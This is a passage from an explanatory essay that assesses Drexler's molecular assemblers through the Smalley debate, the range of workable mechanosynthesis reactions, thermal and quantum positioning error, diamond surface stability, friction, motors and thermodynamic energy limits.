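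The researchers then made a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the energy of that bond to 5.49 eV, and they shortened the legs that attach the tool to its base. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, at 4 and 77 kelvin. Smalley had written that simple motion in a few directions cannot make precise chemistry happen as desired. Here motion in one direction was enough, because the team had chosen a molecule whose other bonds were less likely to break. This is what Drexler meant when he told Smalley that a designer should change conditions that give the wrong product.

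### "A very, very short list"

Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the conditions and products that work reliably would amount to "anything but a very, very short list". This is his best objection. He claimed that too few positioned reactions would work for anyone to build anything like an assembler, not that none could work.

Smalley gave no law of nature that limits the length of the list of workable reactions, and his letters contain no survey of reactions. Freitas and Merkle reply that some unworkable reactions do not rule out a great number of workable ones. That is true, but it doesn't show that many workable ones exist. In their 2003 exchange, Drexler and Smalley each treated the other's failure to answer as a concession. Drexler wrote that Smalley's straw man might lead an observer to suspect that nobody had a valid criticism. Smalley wrote that since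 Drexler had offered no working strategy, he must implicitly agree that the idea could not work, and ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of scaring children.

They agreed on more than this suggests. In 1997 Smalley had told Pescovitz that a bare mechanical finger couldn't build with atoms, but he said of one with a catalyst or enzyme at its end, "I think you can do it." In 2003 he accepted again that a machine using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry, though he thought it would need a liquid, probably water, which would limit what it could make. He conceded only that a machine could guide some reactions precisely, not that it could guide enough of them, but the Foresight Institute announced that he had conceded the central scientific issue.

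Drexler cited ordinary chemistry as evidence that the list of workable reactions would be long. Chemists already use solutions and hot gases to make metals, semiconductors, diamond and an enormous range of organic molecules, and he expected positional control to extend what they can do. But many of those reactions depend on a surrounding solvent or catalyst to stabilize the reacting molecules as they cross the energy barrier. Drexler proposed attaching groups of atoms beside the reactive ones to do the same. Each tool would in effect carry a piece of an enzyme, which is close to what Smalley said it would need. Designing these groups may take separate work for every reaction, as Garfinkel had suspected in 1990.

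A short list of reactions might still be enough for some purposes. Ribosomes join amino acids with one kind of reaction, and from 20 standard amino acids they could in principle make about 10<sup>130</sup> different chains 100 units long. A machine that builds solid objects could also repeat a few operations many times. In Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, Jones compares these operations to the basic instructions of a computer. In one procedure, the machine would clear a spot on the surface, fetch a building block, bond it there and cap any free bonds.

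The surroundings of the reaction site keep changing as a crystal grows. The end of a protein chain is much the same from one step to the next, but a growing crystal has edges, corners and gaps, and an operation that works in the middle of a flat face may fail at its edge. Blue and colleagues found that results with their germanium tool depended on where it touched the silicon. When they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged themselves into a new pair. Because nearby atoms influence the reaction, as Smalley pointed out, a designer has to count each combination of tool and site as a separate entry on the list, and some of the sites will change while the machine is working.

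Advocates usually respond by avoiding the difficult cases. Moriarty quotes Merkle's suggestion to ban intermediate structures with many dangling (unpaired) bonds. He also quotes Chris Phoenix, another supporter of Drexler's ideas, who wrote that if the atoms of a proposed surface rearrange, the designer should choose a different surface. Moriarty answered that very few surfaces do not rearrange. Each case the designer avoids rules out some products, so the strategy moves further from a machine that can build almost anything.

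How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. A universal assembler would need a list of reactions covering most of the periodic table, and there is little reason to think such a list exists. A nanofactory that made only diamond parts would need far fewer reactions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty himself said that Drexler had made "a careful and clever choice" of system in "Nanosystems", but he couldn't see why anyone thought the same schemes would extend to practically every element.

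Chemists have not settled whether the list of reactions is long enough even for diamond, and they can only do so one reaction at a time. The CBN papers of 2025 and 2026 add a few reactions, all for silicon surfaces: removing hydrogen, removing the silicon itself, and adding carbon in pairs. A diamond nanofactory would need its own set of reactions, and they would have to work at every kind of site that appears as the part grows.

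## Heat, quantum uncertainty and the precision of small machines

Even a well-chosen reaction goes wrong if the tool shakes enough to touch the wrong atom. In Garfinkel's 1990 debate with Drexler, a chemistry professor at MIT objected that Drexler treated molecules as mechanical parts, when they are not rigid but vibrate and bend, as do tightly cross-linked networks of carbon atoms. Drexler replied that everything vibrates and bends, and machines work regardless. But he agreed that thermal vibrations become a crucial issue at very small sizes.

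Molecular machines work in living cells, which answers the early critics who, as Freitas and Merkle recount, thought that heat or quantum effects ruled out all such machines. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler cites DNA copying, in which some cells make less than one error in 100 billion steps. But cells get that accuracy partly by proofreading and correcting the copy, so it is weak evidence about whether a stiff arm can place a molecule correctly the first time. That depends on how far the arm shakes, which can be estimated with two short formulas.

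### How far heat moves a tool

A tool on the end of an arm behaves much like a weight on a spring. If something pushes it sideways, the arm pulls it back with a force that grows in proportion to the distance. Heat keeps the tool moving around its resting position, and a standard result called equipartition, which Poggio Lab's *Nanomechanics Script* introduces at the start of a university course, gives the average energy stored in the spring as ½*kT* for each direction of movement. Pushing a spring through a distance σ takes ½ × stiffness × σ², so

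½ × stiffness × σ² = ½*kT*, and therefore σ² = *kT* ÷ stiffness

where σ is the typical distance between the tool and its target (strictly, the root-mean-square distance in one direction).

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the thermal energy *kT* is 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Scanning probe microscopes can hold a tip with a stiffness of about 10 newtons per metre. Dividing *kT* by this stiffness and taking the square root gives the tip's typical displacement, 0.02 nanometres, which is about 13 percent of the 0.15 nm between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. That displacement is well within the precision of about 0.1 nm that Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, expects from a rigid assembler working in a vacuum.

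The arm's weight does not appear in the formula, so a heavy arm and a light one of equal stiffness stray equally far, though the heavy one swings more slowly. Size matters because it affects stiffness. An arm shrunk to a tenth of its size in every dimension is a tenth as stiff, so it shakes about three times as far, while everything around it is ten times smaller.

Thickness matters even more. A solid diamond cylinder with the outer dimensions of Drexler's arm, 100 nm long and 30 nm across, has a sideways stiffness of about 120 N/m by the standard formula for a beam fixed at one end. Halving the thickness cuts this sixteenfold, to about 7 N/m. Drexler's arm would be less stiff than the cylinder because it has joints and because its four million atoms would fill only about a third of the space, but it could lose three quarters of the cylinder's stiffness and still have 30 N/m. An arm a few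 atoms thick would not have this margin. Freitas gives a thermal displacement of about 0.01 nm for a diamondoid rod 10 nm long and 1 nm wide, and about 0.1 nm for one of the same length but only 0.3 nm wide.

Some of Drexler's early ideas fail for this reason. In 1986 he suggested mounting a moving part on a single chemical bond so that it could turn freely. In his 1990 reply to Garfinkel, he wrote that single bonds were too weak and elastic to serve as bearings for gears, and that sliding surfaces would work better. The failure was specific to the single-bond design, and he responded by changing the design.

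### The blur that remains without heat

Quantum mechanics adds a second source of error. As Strassler, in *Zero-Point Motion*, explains, no object can have a known position and be absolutely still, so a weight on a spring keeps some motion even at absolute zero. Its lowest possible energy is ½*ħω*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *ω*, the rate of vibration, is √(stiffness ÷ mass). Half of this energy is in the spring. Setting ½ × stiffness × σ² equal to ¼*ħω* gives

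σ² = *ħ* ÷ (2 × √(stiffness × mass))

Zero-point error depends on mass. An arm of four million carbon atoms weighs about 8 × 10<sup>−20</sup> kilograms. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, its zero-point error is roughly 0.0002 nm, about one-eightieth of the error from heat at room temperature. For a single carbon atom held by a bond of 440 N/m, the zero-point error is about 0.004 nm, slightly more than the 0.003 nm given by the heat formula. A hydrogen atom weighs only a twelfth as much, so its zero-point error is nearly twice carbon's at the same stiffness.

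Zero-point motion therefore matters most for light atoms in stiff bonds, and for anything very cold. Union College's *The Quantum World* points out that what counts as cold depends on the rate of vibration. The zero-point formula gives a larger error than the heat formula does below a temperature of *ħω*/2*k*, which is about 570 kelvin for the carbon atom but only 0.04 kelvin for the arm. Freitas finds that at body temperature the heat formula is within about 10 percent of the full quantum result for any displacement above 0.01 nm. Rintamaki, who checked Drexler's chapter on the subject, agrees that quantum effects are minor for rods a nanometre or more in size.

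The uncertainty principle is a real physical limit, but it falls well short of ruling out assemblers. People who see it as a greater obstacle may be thinking of electrons, which are so light that the uncertainty in their positions determines the size of an atom. The nucleus is thousands of times heavier and gives the atom a fairly definite position. Drexler noted that molecules would not exist if their atoms did not stay more or less in place.

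### How precision becomes reliability

A typical error of 0.02 nm sounds harmless, but a machine that places billions of atoms has to worry about rare, large errors. Suppose a tool does damage if it strays 0.1 nm from its target. At 10 N/m, straying that far takes about twelve times *kT*, and the chance that heat supplies the energy falls exponentially with the amount needed:

chance of error ≈ *e*<sup>−energy/*kT*</sup>, where energy = ½ × stiffness × distance²

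For an arm that is equally stiff in both sideways directions, this is exactly the fraction of time the tool spends more than the given distance from its target. The table shows the results for a distance of 0.1 nm at room temperature and at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

| Stiffness | Typical error at 300 K | Chance of straying 0.1 nm at 300 K | The same chance at 77 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 30 in 100 | 1 in 110 |
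| 3 N/m | 0.037 nm | 3 in 100 | 7 in 10 million |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 6 in a million | 4 in 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 30 N/m | 0.012 nm | 2 in 10<sup>16</sup> | effectively none |

Tripling the stiffness from 10 to 30 N/m reduces the typical error by less than half but makes large errors about 30 billion times rarer. In this model, an arm needs a stiffness of about 29 N/m to match the error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> that Drexler calculated for his arm. That stiffness is plausible for a diamond arm as thick as his.

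No designer can reduce the chance of error to zero, because chemical bonds have finite stiffness and no arm is perfectly rigid. Since errors add up over many steps, Freitas and Merkle call the error rate perhaps the most significant limit on building a bigger version of one of their assembler designs.

The figures in the table are much less certain than they look because they depend heavily on the choice of 0.1 nm as the harmful distance. If a reaction needs the tool to be within 0.05 nm of its target, an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m will leave the tool too far away about 5 percent of the time. If the reaction tolerates 0.15 nm, the error rate drops to about two in a trillion. The right distance depends on the chemistry of each tool and site, so no single error rate applies to mechanosynthesis in general.

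The formula also gives the chance of error at a single instant, but a real operation takes time. An arm like Drexler's would vibrate a few billion times a second, so the tool would have thousands of chances to stray during an operation lasting a microsecond. If the wrong reaction happened at the first touch, an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m might spoil more than one operation in a hundred, while one of 30 N/m would still spoil far fewer than one in a billion. The true rate should be lower, because the wrong reaction often has its own energy barrier and the tool has to be close enough to the surface when it strays.

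The surface also pulls on the tool. As the gap closes, this attraction can grow faster than the arm's restoring force, and the tool jumps the rest of the way. Users of atomic force microscopes call this "jump to contact". The simple model leaves it out because it assumes the arm is the only spring. Rintamaki accepts Drexler's use of linear springs as common practice in physics, but wants numerical bounds on how far the approximation holds. Large errors are most likely to fall outside those bounds, so a figure such as two in 10<sup>16</sup> is best read as "very rare" and not as a prediction.

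### What cooling buys

Cooling an arm reduces thermal error in the same way as stiffening it. Going from room temperature to 77 kelvin divides *kT* by about four, which halves the typical error and makes large errors as rare as they would be with an arm four times as stiff. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m strays by about 0.002 nm.

Cold also makes reactions more selective. The 0.1 eV difference in energy barriers gives 47 wanted reactions for each unwanted one at room temperature, and would give about 3.5 million at 77 kelvin. But cold slows the wanted reaction too, so the machine has to press the molecules together to lower that reaction's barrier.

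Today's microscopes also drift less in a cold, steady environment. A metal part one centimetre long can grow by 0.1 nm when it warms by a thousandth of a degree, so a microscope at room temperature slowly moves off its target. Drexler's arm would hardly be affected, because a piece of diamond 100 nm long grows by only about 0.0001 nm per degree. Some of the difficulty of working at room temperature therefore comes from the size of today's instruments and would not apply to a nanoscale arm.

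Refrigeration cannot remove zero-point motion or stop a hydrogen atom from tunnelling through a barrier. Nor does it correct a tool aimed at the wrong spot or prevent an unwanted reaction that has no barrier. Thermodynamics also sets a minimum amount of work for refrigeration. Moving one joule of heat from 77 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.9 joules of work, and moving it from 4 kelvin takes at least 74. This work is minor for a slow machine but could be large for a fast factory that generates a lot of heat through friction.

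A factory could run cold inside and still make useful products, provided they work when they warm up, but a medical robot has to operate at 310 kelvin. CBN's silicon-removing tool succeeded every time in tests at 4 and 77 kelvin, but those tests do not show how often it would succeed at room temperature.

### When the whole machine shakes

All these calculations treat the arm as a spring with one end fixed to a motionless base. In a real machine, the base and the workpiece also move.

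The chemist Martin Moskovits objected that a nanobot's limbs would jitter, making it an inaccurate assembler. According to a reply published by the Foresight Institute, the literature had dealt with this objection repeatedly, including in "Nanosystems" and a 1997 paper by Merkle on positioning devices. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the tip of one arm can be accurate enough.

In a blog post from the mid-2000s, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones accepted that "Nanosystems" sets out the right framework for calculating thermal noise, and that the tip's error can be smaller than an atom. He considered this necessary for the machines to work, but doubted that it was sufficient. Drexler had applied the calculation to only one engineering design, a molecular positioner. A nanofactory would also need closely fitting gears, bearings and motors, all flexing at once.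 Computer simulations already showed such parts wobbling, even with the structures held still at fixed points. In reality, Jones wrote, the supports and mountings would be "just as wobbly".

The effect of a soft mounting is easy to calculate. When springs are joined end to end, their flexibilities add:

1 ÷ total stiffness = 1 ÷ stiffness of arm + 1 ÷ stiffness of mounting + 1 ÷ stiffness of the workpiece's holder

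If each of the three has a stiffness of 30 N/m, their combined stiffness is only 10 N/m. The chance of straying 0.1 nm then rises from two in 10<sup>16</sup> to six in a million, even though the arm is as stiff as before. Freitas and Merkle likewise say in their design work that engineers must watch the stiffness of everything in the loop from the tool tip to the workpiece. They compare a machine with too much thermal noise to a person with Parkinson's disease trying to repair a wristwatch.

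Jones probably overstates the problem for a simple machine. A solid block of diamond 100 nm on each side has a stiffness of about 100,000 N/m when squeezed, so an arm bolted to it would lose almost no stiffness. If the block also holds the workpiece, much of the block's shaking moves the tool and workpiece together and does no harm. Designers can also replace a jointed arm with a Stewart platform, a small table on six adjustable legs, which is stiffer because the legs stretch and compress instead of bending. Freitas and Merkle use two of these platforms in their assembler.

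His objection is stronger for machinery with many small moving parts, each mounted on another. Ordinary engineering relies on parts that fit closely. In the 1959 talk that Drexler reprints with his book, Feynman asked how far one could shrink a car whose parts had to be accurate to 4/10,000 of an inch. If the smallest practical error is ten atoms, the car could shrink about 4,000 times, to about a millimetre across. He added that a car redesigned for looser tolerances could be much smaller. Drexler's parts are far smaller than Feynman's, and many would need to fit to within a fraction of an atom's width. Atoms of the same kind are identical, so two correctly built parts would have exactly the same shape, which is an advantage over car parts, but heat would still keep changing the gap between them.

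Two hypothetical gears, each about 10 nm across, slip whenever their shafts move apart by 0.1 nm. At room temperature, if a stiffness of 10 N/m holds them together, they vibrate several billion times a second and slip about 50,000 times a second. At 30 N/m they slip about once every four days. At 60 N/m they would probably not slip once in the age of the universe. A moderate change in stiffness can therefore make the difference between a useless mechanism and a dependable one, and a rough estimate of a gear train's stiffness could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

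Larger, thicker parts shake less in proportion to their size, but they are heavier and vibrate more slowly, which limits how fast the machine can run. Enlarging the parts would therefore make nanofactories slower, and so less attractive, but not impossible.

Rintamaki concludes from Drexler's chapter that positional uncertainty is not the big problem and that friction deserves more attention. The numbers for single rods and arms support this conclusion, but the chapter's methods apply to springs, rods and pistons, and do not show that a whole gear train will keep its alignment. Jones wrote in Physics World (2004) that close tolerances would be very difficult to achieve because Brownian motion, the constant jostling caused by heat, shakes the parts so much. He does not claim that heat forbids such machines, but he thought engineers would do better to copy cells, which use this motion to move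 molecules around and change their shape.

It is therefore unsettled whether complex mechanisms with tight tolerances can work at room temperature. Jones proposed simulating machines of some complexity at realistic temperatures, with heat shaking the mountings as well as the moving parts. One of his readers suggested starting with a diamondoid clock, to see whether it would shake apart and whether its minute and hour hands would stay in step.

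## Stable parts, friction and waste heat

A diamond clock could fail even if its parts were stiff enough. The atoms in each gear also have to stay where the designer put them, and the gears have to slide past one another without turning much of the driving energy into heat. Heat makes a part more likely to lose its shape.

### Diamond with a graphite skin

Inside a diamond, every carbon atom bonds to four neighbours. An atom on a bare surface lacks one or two of these neighbours, which leaves it with dangling bonds. Surface atoms therefore often shift and bond to each other, a process called surface reconstruction. In a gemstone this alters a negligible fraction of the atoms, but a part a few nanometres wide is largely surface. Khabibrakhmanov and Sorokin (2020), in *Carbon on the nanoscale*, modelled a particle of 660 carbon atoms that needs 320 hydrogen atoms to occupy its dangling bonds.

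The first challenge in Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* is whether the parts would be stable. Advocates had designed their gears and bearings with modelling software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Experiments on clean surfaces show that this assumption usually fails. Jones gives the example of small diamond clusters, some of which settle into a form with graphite-like carbon on the outside.

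Raty, van Buuren and Galli (2002), in *Nanodiamonds*, simulated a cluster of 275 carbon atoms with a bare surface. The outer atoms rearranged into a curved shell around a diamond core. The shell resembled a fullerene, a hollow cage of carbon pentagons and hexagons. Clusters two and three nanometres across behaved similarly. The team also measured X-ray absorption in real nanodiamonds, about 4 nm across, from the residue of explosions. They found a peak at an energy where fullerenes have a similar peak and ordinary diamond has none. Researchers call the clusters "bucky diamonds", after the buckyballs that Smalley helped to discover.

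A gear tooth that turned into a curved shell would be useless, but a designer can prevent this by attaching a hydrogen atom to each dangling bond. Khabibrakhmanov and Sorokin found that their hydrogen-covered particles kept the structure of diamond almost unchanged, while bare ones rearranged, and some grew fullerene-like caps at the corners.

Freitas and several Russian colleagues used about 1.5 million processor-hours of calculations to test simple blocks of the kind a nanofactory might use. The study's abstract appears in Foresight Institute's *Theoretical work establishes structural stability of nanoscale diamond structures* (2011). Hydrogen-covered cuboids and octahedra up to 2 nm across stayed diamond. Bare octahedra of that size reconstructed, and so did bare cuboids smaller than 1 nm. They also found that at least three neighbouring hydrogens can be missing, even from the face most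 likely to turn graphitic, without disturbing the diamond beneath. This result matters as much, because an assembler would have to remove some hydrogen to add carbon.

At the smallest sizes, hydrogen-covered diamond may be the lowest-energy form. *Edging towards an understanding of CH/CH2 on nano-diamonds* (2021) cites calculations in which it has lower energy than flat, graphite-like molecules when its radius is below about 1.5 nm.

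Surface reconstruction therefore rules out some bare diamond parts, but not diamond parts in general. However, blocks are the easiest case, and Jones expected trouble with shapes that depart from simple compact clusters. A calculation on a cube provides little evidence about whether a gear, which has thin teeth, or a ring-shaped bearing, which is diamond bent into a circle, would be stable.

### How long a strained part would last

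A structure is stable if no other arrangement of its atoms has a lower free energy. It is metastable if a lower arrangement exists but an energy barrier stands in the way. Large diamonds are metastable, because graphite has the lower energy at ordinary pressure. A machine part can be metastable too, provided it lasts longer than the machine needs it. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how often it will rearrange:

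rate = attempt frequency × *e*<sup>−barrier/*kT*</sup>

Atoms in a solid vibrate about 10<sup>13</sup> times a second, and each vibration counts as one attempt to cross the barrier. The table gives the average wait before one weak spot rearranges.

| Barrier | Average wait at 300 K | Average wait at 400 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 eV | 1.7 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.5 eV | 50,000 years | 9 days |
| 2 eV | 13 trillion years | 50,000 years |

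Thirteen trillion years is about 900 times the age of the universe, but a large machine has many weak spots. If every atom in a kilogram of diamond could cross a 2 eV barrier to a different arrangement, about 125,000 atoms would do so every second. Over a year, that is still only about one atom in ten trillion. Drexler's four-million-atom arm would go about three million years between such events.

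Parts with bent or stretched bonds are at real risk of shorter waits, because strain can lower the barrier. At room temperature, every 0.06 eV off the barrier shortens the wait tenfold. A strained bearing with a calculated barrier of 1.3 eV would have a wait of about 22 years. If the calculation is off by up to 0.2 eV in either direction, the true wait could be anywhere from three and a half days to 50,000 years.

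At room temperature, ordinary diamond turns into graphite far too slowly to matter. *Diamond-to-graphite transformation under hypersonic impact* (2026) lists barriers equivalent to about 7.5 and 12 eV for two of diamond's faces. *Photochemical Hazes in Exoplanetary Skies with Diamonds* (2024), which models diamond dust in exoplanet atmospheres, uses a much lower barrier of about 2 eV at temperatures below about 1,900 kelvin. Even with this lower barrier, graphite would take about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> years to advance 0.2 nm into a diamond at room temperature. At 1,000 kelvin it would take about seven months.

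No natural law prevents a diamond part from lasting as long as anyone could want, but that doesn't settle whether a particular gear would last. Jones asked for proper calculations on the parts that advocates had drawn, using density functional theory, a standard approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. He told a reader who thought the matter was nearly settled that "none of us are able to do density functional theory in our heads". The 2011 study did such calculations for blocks, but the stability of more elaborate parts remains unsettled until someone does the same for them.

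### Friction as leaking energy

When a shaft turns, its atoms all move together. Friction turns some of the energy of that motion into heat, the random vibration of individual atoms. If chemical bonds were perfect springs, each pattern of vibration would keep its own energy, but real bonds get stiffer when squeezed and softer when stretched, which lets energy pass from one pattern to another. Jones therefore doubted that "friction" was a useful concept for such small parts, and preferred to think of energy leaking out of the driven motion.

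Harrison, White and colleagues (1995), in *Investigation of the atomic-scale friction and energy dissipation in diamond*, simulated one diamond surface sliding over another and found that some of the energy of sliding went into making the layers of atoms at the interface vibrate and rotate.

A force can resist motion without wasting energy. A surface atom sliding over another surface climbs over a series of bumps. If it descends each bump smoothly, it pushes the part forward and returns the energy. Energy is lost when the atom sticks, then snaps forward and is left vibrating. Two matching crystal surfaces can interlock like a pair of egg boxes, so that all their atoms climb and snap together. If the crystals don't match, or one is turned, some atoms climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel. Physicists call the resulting low friction structural superlubricity.

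Jones accepted that friction between clean diamond surfaces would be very low by everyday standards, particularly if the two crystals did not line up. But he wrote that the estimates in "Nanosystems" were "much too low" where he could compare them directly with simulations, citing 1992 work by Harrison's group, though he did not say by how much. Similarly, Rintamaki reports that later researchers found more sources of friction in Drexler's mechanical computers than Drexler had counted. Drexler's friction estimates therefore deserve less trust than his numbers for the stiffness of an arm.

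How much this matters depends on the area and speed of the sliding surfaces. A kilogram of diamond cut into cubes 100 nm wide has about 17,000 square metres of surface. Suppose that 1 percent of this area slides at one centimetre a second, about the speed at the surface of a joint 10 nm across that swings back and forth a million times a second. The heat produced depends enormously on the kind of surface. For comparison, Rintamaki cites Drexler's estimate that a one-kilogram nanofactory would make a kilogram of product in about an hour while giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat.

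| Sliding surfaces | Resistance per unit area | Heat from 170 square metres at 1 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nested carbon nanotubes, simulated | about 4 pascals | 6 watts |
| Misaligned graphite, measured at a much lower speed | about 500 pascals | 900 watts |
| Hydrocarbon-coated microscope tips on diamond, measured | 100 to 500 million pascals | 170 to 850 megawatts |

A nanofactory whose parts rubbed together like the microscope tips would destroy itself at once. With surfaces as slippery as the graphite, it would still use up most of its heat allowance on friction. It is feasible at Drexler's speeds only if nearly all its moving parts have superlubric surfaces or something equally good, and there is now strong evidence that such surfaces exist.

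### Almost frictionless surfaces

Advocates recognised the problem early. Freitas and Merkle point out that in 1959 Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and that in 1987 Drexler analysed how a bearing's symmetry affects its static friction, the force needed to start it moving. If the inner and outer rings have mismatched patterns of atoms, the patterns can stay mismatched however far the shaft turns. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl made a sliding bearing from nested carbon nanotubes. The Foresight Institute reported this with some satisfaction in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings* (2000), because a commentary in Science had credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique.

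The nanotube figure in the table comes from Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*. They simulated a nanotube turning inside another at 300 kelvin, along with a proposed joint in which a rotor hangs between single carbon bonds in a rigid diamond-like housing. They estimated the drag from the random jitter in the rotor's speed, because the collisions that jostle a rotor are the same ones that slow it down. The power lost to drag is

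power = drag coefficient × (rate of turning)²

The carbon-bond joint has a coefficient of 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup> kg m²/s. At a billion turns a second, it would lose about 8 × 10<sup>−25</sup> joules per turn, or one five-thousandth of *kT*. The nanotubes would lose 120 times as much, or about 2 percent of *kT*.

Because the power lost to friction rises with the square of the speed, running a joint at a tenth of the speed cuts its power loss a hundredfold and its loss per turn tenfold. A designer can therefore reduce excess heat by running the joint more slowly. Slowing down helps much less when surfaces stick and snap, since each snap wastes a similar amount of energy however slowly the part moves. The joints in these simulations are also close to ideal. The nanotube model, for instance, leaves out any energy lost through the housing.

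The best measurements are from graphite. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, grew nearly perfect single crystals and cut them into square sliders up to 0.2 mm wide. They placed each slider on another graphite crystal, turned at an angle to it, which was 11 degrees in the contact they examined most closely. When they raised the load on a 0.1 mm slider from 0.001 to 0.5 newtons, the friction rose by less than two millionths of the added load.

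That result shows that very low friction also occurs outside simulations, but a nanofactory would be a harsher test. The sliders moved at only 10 micrometres a second, a thousandth of the speed in the table. When the team rotated a slider far enough, it locked so firmly that their apparatus could not move it. Friction also grew more slowly than area, so smaller sliders had more friction per unit area. Parts tens of nanometres wide would be about a thousand times narrower than the smallest slider in the experiment, and edges would make up far more of their contact area.

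Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent incommensurate amorphous/crystalline meta-interfaces enable engineering-grade superlubricity*, write that defects, edges and boundaries between crystals restore high friction in real machinery. They also found that two twisted layers of molybdenum disulphide, a common solid lubricant, readily rotate back into alignment. They instead slid the lubricant against a form of carbon with no regular crystal pattern, which cannot line up with it at any angle.

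Damage is harder to prevent by design. Superlubricity remains largely confined to carefully controlled laboratory conditions, according to *Directional commensurability stabilizes structural superlubricity in patterned mesoscale interfaces* (2026), and it breaks down once the sliding surface is damaged. Very little damage might be enough. In a simulation by a group at the U.S. Naval Academy, a single ethane molecule trapped between two hydrogen-covered diamond surfaces loses a hydrogen atom as the surfaces slide, and the rest of the molecule bonds to one of them.

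Friction is therefore an engineering difficulty for a single well-made bearing. It is still unsettled whether trillions of bearings could stay undamaged at the speeds Drexler proposed.

### The motor that nobody has finished designing

To drive the shafts, "Nanosystems" proposes an electrostatic motor, which Jones describes as a Van de Graaff generator run in reverse. The generator turns mechanical work into voltage by carrying electric charge on a moving belt to a metal dome. The motor uses an outside voltage to pull on charges around the rim of a rotor, which makes it turn.

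The rim picks up its charge through electrical contact with materials of different work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material. When two such materials connect, electrons flow from one to the other until the two reach equilibrium, leaving one positive and the other negative. In Drexler's design, the electrons tunnel across a small gap because metal surfaces that touched would probably stick together.

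Jones thought the motor concept "very ingenious" but found only a broad outline in the book. The outline doesn't specify the materials, and small metal parts are especially likely to have unstable surfaces. It also doesn't show how the rotor would keep its distance from the contacts while everything shakes. Because a tunnelling current is very sensitive to the width of the gap, a wobble that a gear might tolerate could keep the motor from getting enough charge. Jones asked for a design that specified every atom, and for tests of that design.

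The motor's claimed performance is also hard to believe. Drexler calculated a power density of more than 10<sup>15</sup> watts per cubic metre, or a megawatt per cubic millimetre, but Rintamaki notes that the calculation neglects electrical resistance and friction. Drexler's cooling system, a slurry of tiny ice particles, would remove 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre, using about 0.8 litres of slurry a second. If the motors wasted 1 percent of their power, they would produce a hundred times as much heat as this system could remove, unless they filled less than 1 percent of the machine.

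A nanofactory could work with a much lower power density than Drexler claims for his motor. A motor with a millionth of that power density could deliver 1.1 kilowatts from about a cubic centimetre. A different device might also work, and one of Jones's readers suggested an electrostatic actuator that moves a lever between two positions. Jones's criticism shows that Drexler's motor is one of the book's black boxes, but it doesn't show that a small electric motor is impossible.

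### The energy costs that nobody can avoid

Every design must conserve energy, but this is not much of an obstacle here. Freitas estimates that making diamondoid from suitable ingredients would release about 15 megajoules (MJ) of chemical energy per kilogram, of which the mills, rotors and computers might turn 3 MJ into heat. Assembling small blocks into larger structures could then use as much as 9 MJ per kilogram, or as little as 0.5 to 1 MJ if the machinery recovered most of the energy released as the blocks joined.

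Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a machine and its surroundings, a measure of how many arrangements their atoms could have, never falls on average. An assembler therefore cannot power itself from the random motion of surrounding molecules at a single temperature. It can put atoms in order only by using up a supply of energy and passing entropy to its surroundings, usually as heat.

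The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 what this means for computing. Erasing a bit sets a memory to zero whether it held a zero or a one, so that two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which requires heat of at least

*kT* × ln 2 = 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at 300 kelvin

Running the computer cold doesn't help, because the work of refrigeration offsets the saving. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so a gate that keeps enough information to run backwards can use less. Drexler's mechanical logic gates would fall below the minimum in this way, giving off less than 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per switch. A computer built from such gates has to store its intermediate results or carefully undo them.

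The energy a nanofactory needs for computing depends on how many bits it erases for each atom it places. Erasing one bit per atom takes only 0.14 MJ for a kilogram of carbon. Today's electronics use about 10<sup>−18</sup> joules per switch, by Rintamaki's figure, so a single switch per atom would use 50 MJ per kilogram, over ten times the heat that Drexler allows for the whole process. A practical factory would need far better electronics than today's, or would have to leave most of the work to mills that repeat a fixed motion and need little computing.

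Copying a whole machine may have a minimum cost as well. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which appeared in a journal the following year, compared the chance that one bacterium becomes two with the chance that the new one turns back into the food that made it. The more unlikely the reversal, the more entropy the copying must produce:

entropy produced (in units of *k*) ≥ ln(rate of copying ÷ rate of exact reversal)

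England applied this to *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. He estimated the chance of reversal as the chance that water would break all 1.6 billion bonds linking the cell's amino acids within one generation, when each bond lasts about 600 years. He concluded that the bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. The journal version put it at about six times, according to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*. By the same reasoning, copying durable things must release more heat than copying fragile ones. England calculated a minimum of 7 kilocalories of heat per mole for a self-copying RNA molecule and 16 for the same reaction with DNA, which lasts millions of times longer. Diamond's durability would likewise raise the minimum heat released in copying it.

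But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues convincingly that the formula sets no such minimum. A dead bacterium does not turn back into its food but breaks down into other substances by a separate process, and the speed of that process does not determine how much heat copying must release. With the rate at which *E. coli* really die, the formula gives a minimum of only 7.6 *kT* for an entire bacterium, less than the energy in a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. The cell actually gives off about 330 billion *kT*. The second law still applies to every replicator, but England's numbers are estimates for a reversal that never happens, so they are not grounds for ruling out a machine.

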